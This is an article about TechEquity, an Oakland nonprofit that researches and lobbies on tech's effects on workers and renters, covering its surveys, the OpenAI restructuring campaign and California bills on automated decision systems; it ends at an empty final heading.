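# TechEquity: research and lobbying on AI, work and housing in California

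## How TechEquity began and what it set out to change

TechEquity is a nonprofit in Oakland, California, that studies how the technology industry affects workers and renters and lobbies for laws to change those effects. Catherine Bracy, a community organiser who previously worked in political technology, founded the group and still runs it. Since 2024, much of its work on jobs and housing has dealt with software that employers and landlords use to make decisions about people. It supported the No Robo Bosses Act, a workplace measure that became law in 2026. It also co-sponsored AB 1018, a broader bill that had no recorded Senate floor vote when that year's session ended.

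### From the Sears building to a tenant law

In the mid-2010s Uber planned to buy an old Sears department store in Oakland and move 2,500 jobs there. Bracy lived across the street and watched her neighbours protest. In *Safeguards for Tech's Shadow Workforce*, a profile by the MacArthur Foundation, one of the group's funders, she recalls that people in West Oakland expected rents to rise and long-time residents to lose their homes, and did not expect to gain anything from the jobs. Uber sold the building in 2017 without moving in.

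Bracy already knew how to organise programmers. In 2012 she ran the Obama campaign's technology field office in San Francisco, which recruited technologists as volunteers. She then worked at Code for America, a nonprofit that applies technology to government services, where she built a network of more than 50,000 volunteers in over 80 US cities, according to her official TechEquity biography, *Catherine Bracy*.

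Her new group started in 2016, according to TechEquity's *Who We Are* page and most other sources, though TechEquity's *2024-2026 Strategic Plan* gives the year as 2017. It too began with volunteers from the industry. The 2016 election had made many tech workers want to get involved in politics, and TechEquity directed them to local problems. It mobilised some 7,000 of them, mostly to support campaigns that other groups had begun.

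The biggest result was the Tenant Protection Act of 2019, a state law that TechEquity co-sponsored. The act limits most yearly rent increases to 5% plus inflation, up to a maximum of 10%. With inflation at 3%, a landlord can raise a $2,000 rent to at most $2,160. Once a tenant has lived in a home for a year, the landlord can evict them only for reasons listed in the act. The act doesn't cover newer buildings or most single-family houses owned by individuals. TechEquity calls it the biggest expansion of renter protections in American history, which is a generous claim given that New York rewrote its own rent laws the same year. The group found that the act helped only renters who knew their rights, so its volunteers built an online calculator that checks whether a rent increase is legal. TechEquity says tens of thousands of Californians have used it.

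When the pandemic scattered the Bay Area's tech workers, the staff, who had worried mainly about the industry's physical presence in cities, turned to how it employs people and what its products do. From 2021 TechEquity published research on contract workers and on software for screening tenants. It also wrote two voluntary codes, one for companies that hire through contractors and one for makers of property technology. Companies agreed with the codes in principle but, TechEquity concedes, would not change what they did. The group kept talking to companies, but largely because of this failure it put its effort into rules that would bind all of them at once, starting with a 2022 law that requires employers to report pay data on their contracted workers.

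### Money, staff and a second organisation

TechEquity is tiny compared with the industry it lobbies against. In the year to June 2025 it took in $2.77 million, spent $2.90 million and had 17 employees, according to the tax filing in Siviq's *Techequity Collaborative* (the organization's legal name). Almost all the income came from grants and donations. Its income a year earlier was $4.62 million, as ProPublica's *Techequity Collaborative* shows. The drop overstates the decline in its funding, because charities generally book a multi-year grant when the donor promises it, and at the end of that earlier year donors still owed TechEquity $2.36 million.

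The MacArthur Foundation's *TechEquity Collaborative* lists grants to TechEquity totalling about $1.4 million since 2022. The largest, in 2024, was $800,000 over three years. TechEquity says its funders have no say in its policy positions. Bracy is chief executive. Samantha Gordon, a former union organiser, is chief programs officer, Rosita Vivanco is chief strategy and engagement officer, and Caitlyn Fox chairs the board.

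TechEquity Action, which appears beside TechEquity in legislative records, is a separate body because of tax law. TechEquity is a 501(c)(3) charity, so it may lobby only within limits and may not take part in election campaigns. TechEquity Action is a 501(c)(4), which may lobby without a cap and do some electoral work, but its donors get no tax deduction. According to Cause IQ's page *Techequity Action*, it dates from 2020, has no employees and has Bracy as its unpaid chief executive. It has also made grants to TechEquity's research projects. Its revenue was $335,714 in the year to June 2023, the latest on that page.

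The two organisations are legally separate but led by the same person, and records leave it a little unclear how close they are. The charity's latest tax return reports no related organisation, while CalMatters' *TechEquity Collaborative*, an entry in the news outlet's database of state lobbying, groups the two together based on the editors' judgement. The charity can also lobby in its own name. It reported spending $53,098 on lobbying in the year to June 2025, below its limit of $295,187.

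### Automated decisions, and how a California bill becomes law

An automated decision system (ADS) is software that produces a score, classification or recommendation used to assist or replace human judgement about people. For example, a landlord with 40 applications for one flat might use a screening company's software to score each applicant from 0 to 100, based on income, credit record and past eviction cases. The software assists the landlord who reads every file and glances at the score, but in effect replaces the judgement of one who rejects everyone under 60 without reading their files. Applicants may never learn that they were scored, or that their score reflected an eviction case involving someone else with the same name.

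In this example, the screening company is the developer and the landlord is the deployer. Refusing someone a home is a consequential decision, a term that also covers decisions about access to things like work, health care, credit and insurance. Even software as simple as a points formula in a spreadsheet might count, depending on how a legislature words its definition.

In California, outside organisations often propose the bills that deal with such matters. An organisation that does so, or that formally backs a bill, is its sponsor, and legislative analyses list it as the "source". (In Congress the word "sponsor" means the member who introduces the bill.) Only a legislator can introduce a California bill, and that legislator is its author. Bills that start in the Assembly, which has 80 members, carry the letters AB; those that start in the 40-member Senate carry SB. The route from there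 is long:

1. One or more policy committees hear the bill. Supporters and opponents testify, and the author often accepts amendments to win votes.
2. If the bill would cost the state money, it goes to the Appropriations Committee. The committee sets the costlier bills aside on a "suspense file" and later decides them in one rapid batch, without testimony. Many bills die there.
3. The full house votes. An ordinary bill needs a majority of all members, 41 in the Assembly or 21 in the Senate, so an abstention hurts it as much as a no.
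4. The other house repeats the process. If it amends the bill, the first house has to agree to the changes.
5. The governor signs the bill, vetoes it or lets it become law without a signature. Two thirds of each house can override a veto, but this almost never happens.

California's legislative sessions last two years and begin in odd-numbered years. A bill that stalls in the first year can often carry over to the second, and people in Sacramento then call it a two-year bill. If it still hasn't passed when the second year ends, its author has to start again with a new bill.

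### The AI Policy Principles

In March 2024, TechEquity set out what it wanted from such legislation in *AI Policy Principles*, which contains three principles and eleven recommendations. The wording is deliberately broad, so the practical consequences are not immediately clear.

The first principle is that people affected by AI should have a say in the technology that governs their access to work, housing and health care. It would outlaw some systems, including social scoring, which rates people on their general conduct. Workers and communities would have a role in other systems, from design through to monitoring. For example, a warehouse company would have to involve its staff before buying software to set their pace of work. Someone turned down for a job or a flat would get enough information to use their existing rights, such as the right to correct a false record.

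The second principle is that a tool's developer, vendor and deployer should have to show that it does no harm, both before it is used and at intervals afterwards. At present, a renter who suspects a screening tool of discrimination usually has to prove it without seeing how the tool works. TechEquity uses "vendor" to mean a company that packages and sells a system someone else may have built. Laws that require this kind of proof usually call for an impact assessment, which documents how a system performs and whether it disadvantages protected groups. TechEquity also wants public reporting, and regulators with enough staff to read the reports.

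This is the most demanding of the three principles and the hardest to write into a statute. Nobody can prove that a tool does no harm, since any cut-off score turns somebody away. A law has to rely on something measurable instead, such as rejection rates by race or sex, and someone has to decide how large a gap between groups is too large.

The third principle is about concentrated power. Putting it into practice would take stronger antitrust enforcement, limits on how companies collect and sell personal data, publicly held data sets for researchers and some experiments with public ownership. Much of this is the responsibility of antitrust authorities and budget committees and would need separate legislation. TechEquity also asks for more attention to the incentives of the investors who finance the industry, the subject of a book Bracy was then finishing.

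### World Eaters and the case against venture capital

Bracy's book *World Eaters: How Venture Capital Is Cannibalizing the Economy* came out in March 2025. A venture capital fund gathers money from pension funds, endowments and rich individuals and buys shares in young companies, most of which it expects to do poorly. Bracy argues that this way of investing forces companies to grow in harmful ways. In its strategic plan, TechEquity holds venture capital "largely responsible" for worse labour standards and for speculation in housing.

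Consider a hypothetical fund with $100 million, no fees and a target of returning $300 million. It makes 20 investments of $5 million each. Fifteen of the companies return nothing, and four return only the amount invested, for a total of $20 million. To meet the target, the last company must return $280 million, or 56 times the fund's investment in it. If the fund owns a tenth of that company, the company has to be worth $2.8 billion.

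If one of the four middling companies does well by ordinary standards and triples the fund's money, the last company must still return $270 million, 54 times what the fund invested in it. A sound, profitable business therefore barely helps the fund. Nobody can tell at the outset which of the 20 companies will be the giant, so the fund has reason to push all of them to grow as if each were. Under that pressure, even a company whose founder has good intentions will be tempted to replace employees with contractors, sell below cost until its rivals close, or enter a market before regulators have noticed it.

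Bracy therefore wants other sources of early funding for the many start-ups that venture capital does not suit, and regulation that gives investors a reason to provide it. TechEquity planned a programme on capital markets for 2025 to build on the book.

One objection to Bracy's argument is that the few giant companies venture capital produces may justify the harm it does. The economists Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev calculated in 2021 that companies once backed by venture capital made up 41% of US stock market value and accounted for 62% of research spending by public companies. Those figures don't count any harm to drivers, tenants or bankrupt competitors, and they can't show what the same founders would have built with other money. The lack of that comparison also weakens Bracy's case. TechEquity's *Press Room* includes a Bloomberg Markets piece whose headline claims that venture capital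 kills "more value than it creates", but nobody has the evidence to settle that.

TechEquity's favourite example, Google, also raises a problem for the venture capital explanation. Google had about 121,000 temps and contractors in 2019, compared with 102,000 employees, according to a New York Times investigation that the MacArthur Foundation cites. By then Google had been a listed company for 15 years, and its early investors had long been free to sell. Ordinary cost-cutting explains those numbers at least as well as venture capital does. Venture capital could still be responsible if companies keep the habits they form when young, which is plausible but hard to test.

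### EyesOnOpenAI

Bracy had the same worry about OpenAI, on a much larger scale. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 its board created a for-profit arm, which the nonprofit controlled, and capped investors' returns. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to restructure. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state, so he had to judge whether the nonprofit was giving away too much.

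EyesOnOpenAI is a coalition of more than 50 nonprofits, unions and foundations formed around this question. TechEquity is a member, and Bracy regularly speaks for the coalition in public. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *TechEquity* entry lists the coalition as a TechEquity project. But the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity led its main petition, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025).

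The coalition filed that petition in April 2025. It asked Bonta to halt the restructuring until he had calculated the full market value of the nonprofit's assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that value to independent charities. The sum could reach $300 billion, according to the San Francisco Foundation's press release *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. There was a precedent from the 1990s, when nonprofit health care providers became for-profit companies and attorneys general made sure that the charitable money stayed charitable. One of those conversions led to the creation of the California Wellness Foundation.

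In early May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Ten days later, its lawyers argued in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had misunderstood the plan. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would appoint those directors, be able to dismiss them at any time, and own a large share of the company. OpenAI also accused the petitioners of echoing competitors who stood to profit from its downfall, especially Elon Musk.

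OpenAI argued that it needed to restructure to raise money. Rivals were spending tens of billions of dollars, many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its unusual structure, and those who did invest had done so on the condition that the structure change. This supports Bracy's argument because it shows investors changing a charity's business through the terms they set. OpenAI responds that without the money, the charity would soon control nothing important.

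Bonta settled the matter in October 2025 with the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI's nonprofit keeps the sole right to appoint the company's board, through a special class of shares. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee that belongs to the nonprofit can stop the release of a model. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a move of either headquarters out of California. In return, Bonta agreed not to object. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced that Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, would not object either.

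The nonprofit kept control, but the coalition got neither of the things it had petitioned for. The agreement does not include a transfer to independent charities, and Bonta relied on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit.

How much the coalition influenced the result is uncertain. In Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a press release by one of its members, the coalition calls itself one of the driving forces behind the investigation. The dates make this doubtful, because Bonta's office was already questioning OpenAI on 6 December 2024 (The Markup, 2025), and the coalition sent its first letter, San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), the following month. In California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said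 his inquiry had lasted a year and a half, which puts its start in the spring of 2024. The coalition more plausibly influenced OpenAI's retreat in May 2025. OpenAI told Bonta that its board had decided to keep the nonprofit in charge after consulting "civic leaders" and the two attorneys general, though it did not name the civic leaders.

The coalition continued its campaign after the agreement. In May 2026, citing evidence from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, it asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation and to check whether the nonprofit's board was independent enough. By July OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the coalition wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, urged the commission to pause the sale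 or attach conditions until OpenAI disclosed the risks of its structure. They wrote that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit's stake of roughly 26% was a fair price for what it gave up, and that a court could still order OpenAI to hand over more. They also wrote that Bonta's office had confirmed it was still investigating the company. In November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over a separate matter, accusing it of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

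## Gathering evidence on workers, renters and voters

When TechEquity began proposing laws of its own, it had little evidence to show legislators. Official statistics didn't show how many people worked for tech companies through staffing firms, and there was hardly any research on how landlords used screening software. The group has since run surveys and interviews to fill these gaps. It also uses the results in its lobbying, so it matters who answered its questions and how it worded them.

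### Contract workers

A contract worker does a tech company's work but is self-employed or on the payroll of a staffing firm or vendor. TechEquity Collaborative's *A Broken Career Ladder* explains that the Bureau of Labor Statistics records these workers' occupation and employer but not the industry they work in. A tester who spends every day on Google's software is therefore counted as an employee of a staffing agency.

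TechEquity Collaborative's *Announcing the Contract Worker Disparity Project* set out the group's research questions: whether contract workers came from underrepresented groups more often than direct employees, how pay and benefits compared for similar work, who eventually got a permanent job, and whether insecure contracts stopped people from reporting abuse.

TechEquity interviewed contract workers, surveyed them across the tech industry, and added public data and existing research. The project drew on hundreds of workers' accounts, according to a summary for the Aspen Institute by one of TechEquity's advisers. The project found that contract workers get fewer benefits than direct employees. TechEquity Collaborative's *Contract Working Conditions in Tech* describes three recurring problems: management split between the vendor and the tech company, jobs that could end at any time, and a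 "firewall" between contractors and the staff they worked beside. The MacArthur Foundation recounts the case of Melissa Ingle, a senior data scientist on contract at Twitter, who learned from a phone alert one Saturday in November 2022 that she had lost access to the company's systems. A few hours later she learned by email that her pay would stop on Monday, and she got no severance.

With Project Include, a nonprofit that works on diversity in tech, TechEquity Collaborative also found that women, nonbinary people and Black, Indigenous, Latino and Asian workers made up a larger share of contractors than of direct employees. An earlier UC Santa Cruz study had found Black workers overrepresented among Silicon Valley's contracted workers. Trusaic, a company that sells pay-equity software, later reported that contract workers earn less on average and that most of them are men. This could still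 be consistent with TechEquity's finding. For example, if women were 30% of direct employees and 40% of contractors, they would be overrepresented among contractors but still a minority of them.

None of this shows how contracting itself affects pay. Contractors include cooks and security guards as well as engineers, so a gap between the average contractor and the average employee partly reflects different jobs. Separating the two effects requires pay records, held by employers, for contractors and employees in the same role. Tech Policy Press' *Shining a Light on Tech’s Shadow Workforce* explains that TechEquity developed SB 1162, the 2022 pay transparency law, because comparable data barely existed. The law's reporting duty applies to employers with at least 100 contract workers.

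TechEquity's Responsible Contracting Standard, a voluntary code, calls for fair pay and benefits, clear evaluation and a route to permanent work. In a study of the people who train AI, TechEquity and its union partner reported that no major tech company had put such policies into practice by September 2025.

### The people who train AI

TechEquity's *Inside Tech's Shadow Workforce* (2024) linked contract work to the growth of AI. In 2025, TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, surveyed data workers, who label images, rate search results and grade chatbots' answers, usually for a vendor whose client is a large tech company. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the results on 30 September.

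AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* covers 160 workers in the United States, 15 of whom also gave long interviews. The workers reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 over 52 weeks. More than half also had income from at least one other job. Two thirds spent three or more hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Part-time employees had the lowest median wage, at $14.60 an hour. Independent contractors reported a median of $20.50, but they have no right to a minimum wage or overtime.

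Tasks came with an "average estimated time" for 69% of respondents. More than half of this group, or at least a third of the whole sample, said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker said workers could get five minutes to check a three-hour YouTube video. Anyone who took ten minutes still got paid for five. A former worker for Outlier, another platform, described tasks that expired after an hour and paid nothing if unfinished. TechEquity and the union argue that this pressure makes AI systems riskier. That's plausible, but they asked workers about accuracy and did not test the ratings.

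The union piloted the questionnaire with its members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. The introduction to TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* told people that the results would support organisations "working to build worker power". Workers with a grievance had more reason to spend ten minutes on it than those content with the job. The survey is good evidence that unpaid waiting and impossible time limits exist at several vendors, but it is a poor guide to how common they are among data workers, whom the partners estimate to number in the tens of thousands. Some of the percentages also rest on very few people. The 73% who believed they had sometimes earned less than the minimum wage were 16 of the 22 respondents who had worked out their real hourly pay.

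The two organisations want vendors to pay for all working time, including training and waiting, and to give suspended workers an independent appeal. They also want tech companies to count as joint employers, so that Google, for example, would share legal responsibility for the raters its vendors employ and have to take part in union negotiations.

### How tenant-screening software works

TechEquity came to tenant screening with a suspicion. Bracy told the MacArthur Foundation that "we suspect that they're violating fair housing laws", but that nobody could know without data from the companies. Their formulas are secret. The general process is not:

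1. The applicant gives the landlord personal details, proof of income and permission to run background checks.
2. A screening company searches credit files, criminal records and eviction cases for that person. This is where many errors enter. Renters have sued RentGrow, one of the larger companies, after it matched them with inaccurate eviction or criminal records and they lost the home.
3. Software applies the landlord's rules, such as "no evictions in the past five years", or the company's own formula. Some products also predict behaviour, drawing on market data, other tenants' histories or social media. A 2019 sample report from a company called Naborly rated applicants' risk of late payment, property damage, early departure and eviction.
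4. The landlord receives a risk score, a letter grade or a recommendation to accept, accept with conditions or decline. The records behind the result may or may not come with it.
5. The landlord follows the result or weighs it against other facts about the applicant.

Carmen Arroyo of Windham, Connecticut, encountered the third step in 2016, when she asked her landlord to let her son Mikhail move in with her. An accident had left him in a coma for months and unable to care for himself. The landlord's system automatically rejected him because a report from the screening company CoreLogic had flagged a criminal charge that prosecutors had dropped, according to Greenlining Institute's *BIPOC Renters Face Too Many Barriers to Housing in California*.

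Correct records can also produce biased results. Police arrest Black people more often than white people, so a filter that counts arrests rejects more of them, although an arrest doesn't prove guilt. *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs*, an article from Georgetown's law school, makes this point and adds that broad criminal-history filters catch offences irrelevant to whether someone will be a good tenant. Bias in predictions is harder to notice. If a formula predicted more damage in homes with young boys, it would give single mothers with sons lower scores. The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination against families with children, but neither the mother nor the landlord would know it had happened.

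### Screened Out of Housing

In early 2024 TechEquity and Wonyoung So, a doctoral candidate at MIT, surveyed 1,106 renters and 407 landlords in California. Cint, a market research firm, recruited them, and everyone who finished received a reward. TechEquity had tried surveying renters alone the year before and learned little, because few of them could see what part software had played in their applications.

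TechEquity published the results that July in *Screened Out of Housing* (2024). Almost two thirds of the landlords received a score or recommendation from their screening company, and 38% received only that, without the records behind it. While 60% of landlords said they reviewed the result individually, 37% simply followed it. A fifth received predictions about things such as missed payments or property damage. When renters were asked who had screened them, only 3% could name a screening company, and 76% named their landlord or property manager. Some of the 76% may have been right, since a small landlord can do the checks alone.

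TechEquity describes these systems as "AI-powered", but it did not ask landlords about AI. They could report receiving records, a recommendation or a risk score, and a simple points formula can produce a score without AI. Half the landlords said they used Zillow, which, as TechEquity notes, passes on records without scoring anyone. Many landlords use several services, but some may have misunderstood what they were getting.

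TechEquity estimates that as many as 2.2 million of California's 5.9 million renter households could face screening that breaks the Fair Housing Act, based on the 37% of landlords who follow the software's recommendations. The estimate is a stretch, because it treats a landlord with two flats and one with 2,000 as if they housed the same number of people, and because following a recommendation isn't in itself illegal.

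The claim that small landlords depend more on the software is also weaker than it sounds. Landlords with one to four units were 57% of the sample and 62% of those who followed recommendations. That means about 40% of small landlords followed them, compared with 33% of larger ones, and chance could easily produce that gap in a sample of 407. But TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing Update* (2025) also reported greater use among smaller landlords in Georgia and North Carolina, which makes the pattern somewhat more believable.

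TechEquity found that landlords accepted Black and Latino respondents far less often than white ones, even after it controlled for income and other differences. But the renters couldn't say whether software had screened them, so the gap might come from landlords' own prejudice, the records, the software or all three. TechEquity concedes that it has not shown a causal link, but a few pages later it writes that the surveys add evidence that "housing AI is exacerbating rental disparities".

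TechEquity wants landlords to publish their criteria, share every report they receive with applicants and hear appeals. It wants screening companies to meet two requirements from its AI Policy Principles, proof before sale and regular checks. TechEquity later supported general bills on automated decisions that included several of these demands.

Landlords say strict screening protects them. Fred Sutton of the California Apartment Association told LAist that housing providers didn't feel they could rely on the legal process when a tenant refused to pay, which made some less willing to accept a riskier applicant. Screening companies say newer tools are fairer than a credit score alone. Rent Butter, for instance, looks at an applicant's bank transactions, which could help someone with a steady income but little credit history.

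Software also applies the same rule to everyone, while a landlord who reads each file can reject people on a whim and leave no formula to inspect. TechEquity's survey didn't compare the decisions of landlords who use scores with those of landlords who don't, so it can't show whether renters would do better without the software. Landlords who judge applicants themselves may not be very lenient either. Of the 253 lawyers and housing counsellors who answered the survey for the National Consumer Law Center's *Digital Denials* (2023), 54% said private landlords rarely consider an applicant's extenuating circumstances and 24% said they never do. These professionals mostly meet renters who have been turned down, so they probably see landlords' harsher decisions.

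### Rent-setting software and AB 325

Landlords also use software to decide what to charge. Those who subscribe to a service such as RealPage send it nonpublic information, including the rents their tenants actually pay. The software pools this with data from other subscribers, compares it with the landlord's vacancies and recommends a rent for each unit.

Suppose two landlords on the same street each let 100 flats at $2,000 a month and take in $200,000. If only one raises the rent to $2,200, 25 tenants leave for the cheaper building and that landlord's income falls to $165,000. If both raise it, tenants have nowhere cheaper to go nearby, so each landlord loses only five and takes in $209,000. Competition normally keeps either landlord from raising the rent first. Critics argue that shared software removes this restraint, because each landlord can expect rivals to receive and follow similar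 pricing advice. Antitrust law has long banned competitors from agreeing on prices, but investigators look for messages between them, and landlords using the same software don't need to communicate with each other.

Economic Security California's *AI & Affordability in California* (2026), written with TechEquity, quotes a landlord who called the product "classic price fixing". It cites estimates that the practice cost American renters $3.8 billion in 2023 and added $110 a month to rents in Riverside, $99 in San Diego, $62 in San Francisco and $24 in Los Angeles.

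RealPage denies wrongdoing. It says that landlords are free to reject its recommendations and often do, that the software recommends cuts as well as increases, and that rents are high because there is too little housing. The shortage is real, and in a tight market software would raise rents even if it only tracked demand better than a building manager does, so it is hard to say how much of an increase comes from coordination. But RealPage weakened its defense by boasting in its marketing of "every possible opportunity to increase price". In late 2025 the company settled with the US Justice Department. It agreed to stop setting prices with competitors' recent data and to accept a monitor, but it paid no penalty and may still use data more than a year old.

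California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, amended the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. According to Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, the law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and bans coercing anyone into adopting the price it recommends. The law applies to hotels and groceries as well as flats. It also lets a lawsuit go ahead on a plausible claim of conspiracy, even if the plaintiff offers no facts ruling out that each company acted independently.

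AB 325 doesn't ban rent-setting software outright. A landlord who uses a shared tool without any agreement or coercion may still be within the law. The bill also doesn't cover a company that uses its own customer data to charge each customer a different price, as Economic Security California's *Building a Tech Economy That Works for All Californians* (2026) notes. After the legislature passed the bill, the attorney general announced a $7 million settlement with Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, that restricts its use of competitors' private data.

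TechEquity appears to have played a small part in AB 325. Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, the Assembly's majority leader, wrote the bill. TechEquity's clearest connection to it is the memo with Economic Security California, which came out six months after the governor signed the bill and calls for building on the law. The memo shows support for the policy but isn't evidence that TechEquity sponsored the bill.

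### What voters say they want

The memo is one of four in *California's AI Future*, a series that TechEquity published with partner organisations in April 2026 for the state's next leaders. The others cover AI at work, competition in the tech industry, and the politics of AI. Diffusion, the research firm that worked on the politics memo, says its *An AI Agenda for California's Next Leaders* (2026) combines a statewide survey and focus groups with research into industry lobbying. The polling groups voters by their attitudes, as Diffusion and TechEquity had done in a 2025 survey, the California AI Compass.

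TechEquity's *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025) describes a survey of 1,400 adults from an online panel in April and May 2025. The sample included 400 extra Black, Asian American and "tech-savvy" respondents. Two focus groups with 21 people followed in July. Of those surveyed, 55% were more concerned than excited about AI and 33% were more excited. While 59% said the wealthiest households and corporations would benefit, 20% said working people and the middle class would.

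The number TechEquity repeats most often is that 70% of respondents want strong laws on AI. According to Diffusion's *California AI Compass*, respondents could say either that California needs strong laws to force companies to make AI safe and secure because voluntary guidelines aren't enough, or that we should trust companies to innovate responsibly without government interference. Only 18% chose to trust the companies. Those who chose strong laws weren't endorsing any particular bill. The question also offered no middle option, such as enforcing existing laws or regulating only the riskiest uses, and didn't mention costs.

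Another poll shows how much framing matters. For *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, Rosenblatt (2024) asked likely voters about AI while the legislature was considering SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models. Respondents worried that such a law would hurt innovation and jobs, and preferred federal to state policy by two to one.

An independent poll from the same month as the memos falls between these results. DHM Research, an opinion research firm, questioned 500 Californians in April 2026. *Californians Are Using AI at Work but Still Doubt Its Payoff* (Sektnan, 2026) reports that more than 80% backed each of three specific rules for AI. But only 42% wanted California to take the lead, while 38% preferred national rules, a difference too small to mean much in a sample of that size. In TechEquity's survey, more people distrusted the state government to control AI (59%) than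 trusted it (35%), though the federal government did slightly worse.

Rising costs were the top concern in both polls. In DHM Research's *CA Pulse* (2026), 32% named the cost of living or inflation as California's most important problem, and in TechEquity's survey 31% wanted politicians to put inflation and rising prices first. This helps explain why TechEquity now presents AI as a matter of rent, wages and grocery bills.

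Many people in TechEquity's focus groups feared that the industry had already captured their legislators. For the lobbying half of the political memo, Diffusion and TechEquity interviewed legislators, advocates and former industry insiders, and studied lobbying filings, campaign finance records and corporate strategy documents. They tracked how companies lobby on bills, pay for election campaigns, shape how people talk about AI and use the legislature's procedures. The interviews are harder to verify than the public filings, and the advocates interviewed have their own reasons to stress the industry's power.

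*Tech Giants are Spending more than Ever to Shape California Politics* (Kimelman, 2026), a CalMatters investigation, found that tech giants involved in AI and cryptocurrency spent $39 million in 2025 to influence lawmakers and policy in California. That is more than 700 times what TechEquity's charity reported spending on lobbying in the year to June 2025, though the comparison exaggerates the imbalance. The $39 million covers far more than the bills TechEquity works on, and labour unions, which also spend heavily in Sacramento, are often on TechEquity's side.

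## Seeking a general law on automated decisions: AB 331, AB 2930 and AB 1018

TechEquity's surveys could not show whether tenant-screening software discriminates, partly because the companies that sell it keep their formulas secret. A law could require those companies to test their products and show the results to the state. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic Assembly member who represents suburbs east of Oakland, introduced three bills of this kind between 2023 and 2025, and none became law. TechEquity has no documented role in the first, publicly supported the second and co-sponsored the third.

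### AB 331 and AB 2930

AB 331 died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee in 2023. In *California to consider regulating AI algorithm bias again*, Politico reporter Eric He (2024) attributed the failure to broad industry opposition. The bill's successor, AB 2930, contained much the same duties. In 2023, TechEquity was working on a smaller measure, AB 302. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded TechEquity's support for that bill, which became law and ordered an inventory of the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use.

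AB 2930 followed in 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), an analysis of the June text, describes these main duties:

- A developer had to write an impact assessment before offering a tool and every year afterwards. A deployer had to write one too, unless it used an assessed tool unmodified and for its intended purpose.
- If an assessment found a reasonable risk of unlawful discrimination, the company could not sell or use the tool until it had reduced the risk.
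- Deployers had to tell people about the tool beforehand, explain the decision afterwards and let them correct wrong data. Someone facing a purely automated decision could ask for another process, where that was technically feasible.
- Public lawyers could seek $25,000 for each violation involving discrimination, after giving the company 45 days to put things right.

The committee called the bill "author-sponsored", meaning that no outside group had formally proposed it, and named TechEquity Action among the bill's supporters. TechEquity also explained its support in a blog post. In April 2024 a group of other worker, consumer and civil rights organisations offered support only if Bauer-Kahan amended the bill, in a letter published as Consumer Reports' *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024). Consumer Reports and others fully supported the bill after she strengthened it.

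Later amendments narrowed the bill to cover only employment. It ended the session in the Senate's inactive file, which holds bills that nobody is ready to bring to a vote.

### What AB 1018 required in 2025

Bauer-Kahan announced her third attempt in February 2025 alongside labour, consumer and tech accountability groups, according to her office's *Legislation to be Introduced to Protect Californians from AI-Driven Discrimination* (2025). TechEquity Action and SEIU California, the state arm of the Service Employees International Union, sponsored the bill. Their coalition had grown to 48 organisations by June, including the privacy group EPIC, which reported the figure in *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems* (2025).

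AB 1018 again covered housing, health care, credit and other areas as well as jobs, but it treated discrimination differently. AB 2930 would have made a company judge whether its tool was likely to break the law, which few companies would want to put in writing. Under AB 1018, the developer would report facts about the tool instead. If a screening tool approved 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, the developer would have to record that gap, say whether it was necessary and state whether it had considered alternatives. The bill set no maximum gap. Courts would still decide what was unlawful under existing civil rights law, and the developer's records could be used as evidence.

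By September 2025, after several rounds of amendments, the bill would have required developers to assess a new system before release and once a year after that. Older systems would need a first assessment before 2027. From 2030, an independent auditor would check the developer's work. The attorney general could demand an unredacted assessment within 30 days, and developers could not advertise performance that their latest assessment didn't support.

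The bill required a deployer to notify people before and after a decision, hear their appeals and let them correct personal information. The deployer also had to limit the personal data it collected and put an employee in charge of compliance. The attorney general, the Civil Rights Department, the Labor Commissioner and some local prosecutors could sue for up to $25,000 per violation. Individuals could not sue.

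AB 1018 did not cover all tenant screening. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), merely compiling an applicant's records would not be covered, but turning them into a score or a yes-or-no recommendation generally would be. The bill also imposed no duties for using an ordinary credit score.

The Assembly passed the bill 50-16 on 2 June 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 11-2 in July, and the Senate Appropriations Committee approved it 5-2 in August. It then needed only a Senate floor vote and a final Assembly vote on the amendments.

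### The case against it

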